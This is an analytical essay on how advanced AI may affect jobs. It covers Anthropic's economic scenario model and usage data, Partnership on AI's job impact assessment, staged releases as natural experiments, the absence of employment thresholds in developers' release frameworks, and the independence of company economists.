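In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model of the US economy. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI can assist with a task, automate it or leave it unchanged, and it can also create new tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, uses a nurse as an example. AI helps the nurse draft discharge instructions and takes over recording patients' vital signs, but it can't bathe a patient. The nurse also gains a new task, checking how well AI decides which patients to treat first.

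The model has two groups of workers. About 62% are in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The rest, such as electricians, are in occupations that AI does not directly affect. When firms need fewer cognitive workers, some have to find jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises because changing occupation takes time. The table shows the main assumptions and results.

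| For the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Assumed share of the time that people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Assumed share of this use that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Assumed new tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
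| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A short calculation gives the approximate direct effect on productivity. In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the time, and each use brings a gain of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57%:

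0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

GDP rises by more than this because automation also makes investment more profitable, and businesses end up with about 14% more capital.

AI performs or assists with 4%, 12% or 30% of the economy's work in 2030, depending on the scenario (the product of the first two rows). Korinek and colleagues put the figure for mid-2026 at 1.4%. They assumed that AI affected 14% of tasks, the average observed exposure, and that people used it for 10% of the work on those tasks, an estimate based on surveys of firms. The modest scenario requires a threefold increase in three and a half years, and the extreme one a 21-fold increase. Part of the increase may come from a change of measure, because the 14% is based on actual use while the assumptions for 2030 are based on ratings of what is feasible.

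Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations of what different assumptions imply, not predictions, and "attach no probabilities to them". All three scenarios start from the same data for 2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current usage cannot show which one will occur. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The median results were close to the middle scenario, but they reflect what the public expects and do not make that scenario a best estimate.

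The unemployment figures also depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' pay could fall immediately, their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%, but they would earn 42% less than without AI. If their pay adjusted very slowly, 24% of them would be unemployed and the rest would earn slightly more than without AI.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model leaves out the fall in spending that would follow if many people lost their incomes. Such a fall could make the extreme scenario worse for workers. Nolan also cites the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Some economists who reviewed a draft worried instead that it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

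The model also has too few groups of workers, only two, to describe many career changes. Anthropic's guide suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses, but the technical paper classifies healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as cognitive workers. In the model, a programmer who retrained as a nurse would still be in the affected group.

### What Anthropic can learn from its customers and staff

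Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. In the June report, Anthropic linked the usage of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. The data also leave out other companies' models, so a firm that switches from ChatGPT to Claude looks like a new user of AI. If a publisher starts translating books with Claude, the data include its requests but don't show that a translator lost the work.

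Frequent use is stronger evidence about what AI can do than lack of use is. If many businesses automate invoicing with Claude, AI can evidently do at least part of that work. If nobody uses Claude for a task, people may be using another model, or AI may be unable to do it.

Anthropic can also study its own staff, who use AI far more than most workers do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, while code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. But more code does not necessarily mean more useful software. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week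 to read everything their agents produced. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms because the company was expanding quickly. A firm with steady sales might employ fewer people after the same productivity gain.

Only Anthropic could have done most of this research, because only it has the transcripts and personnel records. It also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Claude and was preparing to sell shares to the public. High usage figures help promote Claude, and findings of small effects on unemployment may reassure regulators. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing aggregated data that others can analyse. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses this data to study wages and employment in 321 occupations. But outsiders can't read the private conversations to check how Claude classified them.

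The data could help Anthropic choose what to test before its next release. For example, the shares of API traffic for automated sales outreach and for financial trading each at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, which is a reason to test new models on both. However, the Index may be updated too slowly to guide individual releases. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still showed an update from June 26, although the company had released new models since then.

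Anthropic's *Economics*, the research team's page, describes its purpose as providing data for workers, employers and policymakers. The guide to the scenarios adds that the work will inform the research Anthropic funds and the policies it proposes. Neither mentions the decision to release a model, so Anthropic does not present this research as a check on releases.

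## Proposals to assess effects on jobs before a release decision

Anthropic's usage data describe models already in use. Some researchers want developers to assess effects on jobs earlier, while a company can still change what it builds or how it releases it. *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) sets out a detailed procedure. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, prepared it with a committee of experts and with workers whose employers were introducing AI. The Partnership points out that the AI field has no established way to assess effects on inequality or job quality, whereas medicine tests whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms.

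### The Partnership on AI's job impact assessment

The assessment covers both the number and the quality of formal jobs, and has three steps.

1. Go through 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk. A signal counts as present if the chance of the effect is anything but zero.
2. Work out which groups of workers would gain or lose, by skill, place and demographic group, and how this might change over time.
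3. Repeat both steps for related markets, to include the competitors, suppliers and clients of the firms that would use the system.

Signals of opportunity include higher productivity for low-paid workers without extra strain, new paid tasks, and a system that workers asked for. Signals of risk include closer monitoring, fewer apprenticeships, and work moving to people who earn less or nothing. Under the guidelines, the loss of core tasks deserves attention if a system eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output.

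The "anything but zero" rule works better for a single product than for a general model. If a chatbot is capable, some employer will probably use it to monitor staff or suggest pay cuts. Nearly every release would therefore show nearly every signal, and the list would do little to distinguish one model from another.

The guidelines recommend that developers consult experts from several fields and the workers a system would affect, including people who might want to enter the occupation later. Developers should pay outside contributors and give the most weight to the views of those with the least power. For example, the views of staff monitored by a performance-tracking tool should count for more than those of a manager who likes it. The guidelines also recommend that workers be able to end a project if nobody can fix an unacceptable harm.

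The developer then needs a plan for each risk, starting with the most severe. It can remove the risk, reduce it or compensate the people affected. The guidelines reject the idea of a "net benefit" because benefits to one group do not cancel harms to another. If no plan would work, the developer has a strong reason to change the system, but is not automatically required to withhold it. The guidelines also ask developers to commit publicly to disclosing severe labour-market risks, and to explain what they count as severe.

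Partnership on AI also recommends red teaming, which is used to find harm from malfunction or misuse. A job impact assessment covers the harm a system could cause even when it works as intended.

### A customer service agent as an illustration

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that answers customer service calls. All the figures here are invented. A call centre receives 6,000 simple calls a week, which take 5 minutes each, and 4,000 difficult ones, which take 15 minutes each. Its staff therefore spend 500 hours a week on simple calls and 1,000 on difficult ones.

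If the agent resolves 80% of the simple calls, it removes 400 of the 1,500 hours of work, or 27%, which is well above the 10% mark. Difficult calls also rise from 40% to 77% of those the staff answer. The guidelines use call centres as an example of the risk that automation leaves people with a more demanding job.

The developer can estimate the 80% by running the agent on recorded calls. Much of the rest depends on decisions other people have not yet made.

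| Signal | What the developer can learn before release | What it cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of core tasks | The share of recorded calls the agent resolves | Which calls firms will give it, and whether they will cut staff |
| Harder work for those who remain | The mix of calls left over | Whether employers will raise pay or allow more time per call |
| Training data taken without consent or pay | How it obtained recordings of human agents | Little, since the facts are in its own records |
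| Jobs leaving places with few others | Where call centres are now | Which ones will shrink or close |
| Benefits for consumers | The agent's cost per call | Whether firms will lower their prices |

Even the fall in hours is uncertain. If better service led customers to call 36% more often, with the same mix of calls, the staff would work as many hours as before.

Firms could also use the same model to suggest answers to human agents instead of replacing them. The guidelines call a system a complement to a group of workers if demand for their labour rises when the system gets cheaper, and a substitute if demand falls. Applying this definition directly requires data on prices and employment that do not exist before a release. A member of the Partnership's staff, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, acknowledges that good methods for telling complements from substitutes are hard to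 find.

### Labour demand and automation evaluations

Two contributors to the guidelines argued in an August 2023 commentary for Brookings that AI impact assessments should cover the demand for labour. They knew of no framework from a standards body or international governmental organisation that did this, and no AI company whose "responsible AI" practices did. They opposed leaving this to the market because US tax law favours spending on software over spending on workers, and only 6% of private-sector workers belong to unions. They feared that "so-so" technologies, such as self-service checkouts, would spread, removing jobs without raising productivity much.

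They accept that any forecast will be uncertain, but do not think this excuses failing to ask who will gain and who will lose. This is a good argument for doing an assessment, but it does not show what a company should do with the result, because a general bias towards automation does not make every automated product harmful.

*Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, an article by Manning for the research organisation GovAI, uses the term "automation evaluations" for forward-looking studies of what AI could automate and how this would affect workers. Manning, who also worked on the 2023 exposure study, describes a trade-off between the two main methods. Exposure scores cover the whole economy but depend on judgement. Experiments that give a model to randomly chosen workers are more accurate but cover only a few tasks. One experiment found that using a model saved people 40% of their time on professional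 writing, and another found a saving of 55.8% on a coding task. Neither method can predict adoption, demand or new tasks.

Manning suggests running much larger experiments across a representative range of work, and testing how well AI does workers' tasks on its own, as GDPval later did. Economists could also estimate missing quantities, such as how much more customers buy when prices fall. The other proposal is to study real firms during a staged release, when only some have the model.

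### Staged release as an economic experiment

Manning sees no strong reason to stage a release purely for economic research. But many developers already stage releases for other reasons, and economists could use the difference in timing to estimate effects on jobs. The main difficulty is that the first users are rarely typical. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to cyber defenders first, and economists can infer little about call centre jobs from staffing in cyber defence.

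Drawing lots would solve this problem. Manning does not specify a design or a length, but a study of the customer service agent could work as follows.

1. The developer recruits 400 firms that run call centres and want the agent.
2. It draws lots. Half the firms get access at once, and the other half wait for a year.
3. Researchers record hours, errors, job advertisements, hires, staff numbers and pay in both groups, before and after the first group gets access.
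4. They subtract the change in the waiting group from the change in the early group:

effect = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*W*₂ − *W*₁)

Here *E* is the average outcome in the early group, *W* is the average in the waiting group, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. If hours per 1,000 calls fall from 150 to 110 in the early group and from 150 to 145 in the waiting group, the effect is a reduction of 35 hours. The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as a quiet season.

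A few weeks might be enough to measure hours per call, but not employment. Suppose each centre has 100 workers, 3% of them leave every month, and the early firms, which have the agent, replace only nine in ten of those who leave. The average centre with the agent would lose about 0.15 of a worker in two weeks and about 3.5 workers in a year. Over that year, the waiting firms would make about 7,200 hires and the early firms about 6,400, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. In a one-month preview with ten firms in each group, the waiting firms would make about 30 hires and the early firms about 27, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Real firms would probably react more slowly, because they need time to test the agent and change their staffing plans.

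Pay is harder to study, however long the experiment lasts, because both groups hire from the same pool of workers. If the agent reduced demand for them, pay could fall at the waiting firms too, and comparing the two groups would hide the effect. Firms that got the agent early might also win customers from waiting ones and hire more people, which would make the agent look better for employment than it was. Randomly assigning cities instead of firms would reduce both problems, though call centres in different cities also compete with one another.

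A year is also long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the waiting firms could buy a rival's agent. The experiment would therefore be more useful for later releases than for the model it studied.

### No threshold for jobs

Even a clear finding about effects on jobs would have no defined role in the leading companies' release rules. OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) all link thresholds to particular dangers, none of which concerns employment.

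| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | Provision closest to employment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "Severe harm" includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks |
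| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A threshold for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Job losses could be large enough to count as severe. If a million people each lost $50,000 a year for four years, they would lose $200 billion in total, although employers would save much of that sum and OpenAI might not regard it as damage. But job losses are hard to measure in advance. The rewrite of the framework that Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 may change these criteria.

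One way a model can reach Anthropic's research threshold is by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This tests whether AI can replace workers, but its purpose is to warn that AI progress may accelerate dangerously. Anthropic leaves concerns other than catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic (2026) also states that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when not required to. It could therefore delay a model to protect jobs, but it has no rule for when to do so.

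The published reasons for the best-known interventions of 2025 and 2026 did not include effects on jobs. These interventions include the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, the shutdown of Fable 5 and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whether to delay a model to protect jobs

The first argument against delaying a release is that its effects on jobs are uncertain. A developer can describe a plausible attack with a biological weapon and block requests that would help with it. Job losses, however, are spread across thousands of firms and result from ordinary use, so no filter could prevent them in call centres without making the agent less useful there.

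Delay also deprives consumers of benefits. Partnership on AI cites an analysis which found that US tariffs meant to save jobs in the tyre industry cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job saved. The organisation recommends calculating what consumers gain for each job lost, but calls the acceptable figure "a political question". Elected governments, unlike company executives, have a democratic mandate to answer it, and they can also tax the gains and support people who lose work.

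Competition weakens the effect of any delay. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly writes that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Both companies are discussing severe risks such as weapons, but the argument also applies to jobs, because a firm that wants to automate its call centre can buy from another developer if one delays its release.

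The best argument for restricting a release because of its effects on jobs is that displaced workers can find new jobs more easily if the losses happen slowly. This supports a gradual release, which would slow the losses, more strongly than a delay. Suppose that an AI agent displaces 60,000 workers and that other employers can hire 5,000 of them a month. If the losses occur evenly over six months, 30,000 people are out of work at the end. If they occur evenly over twelve months, other employers can hire people as quickly as they lose their jobs. Delaying the whole release by six months would only postpone the first outcome, unless workers and governments used the time to prepare.

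Job losses can also be difficult to reverse. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a town that loses its main employer can't get it back that quickly. Brookings links job loss to regional decline, addiction and mental illness. The two contributors want to prevent abrupt losses, not all automation. They also suggest a small universal basic income that would grow automatically if AI displaced large numbers of workers. This would protect people regardless of which company's model displaced them, whereas a delay by one developer would not protect people from other companies' models.

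Developers are better placed to warn about a model's effects on jobs than to decide which jobs to protect. They know what a coming model can do before anyone else, and they could publish an assessment without making that political decision. Manning cautions that governments might not make better decisions with more notice.

### The independence of company economists

An early warning is useful only if the company's economists are free to publish bad news. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved the team's economic researchers under a new chief economist.

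In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees had quit over this, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. OpenAI told Wired that its economists do rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects, because it is putting the technology into the world itself.

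OpenAI did publish GDPval that September, and a test showing that models are approaching professionals' standards is hardly reassuring for workers. But its publication doesn't settle the dispute about unpublished studies. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company that wants to reduce the harm it causes, but it would give managers a reason to hold back a finding until they have a solution to announce. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR disclose that the company has removed material from a report, and it could be a model for outside economists who work with a developer's data.
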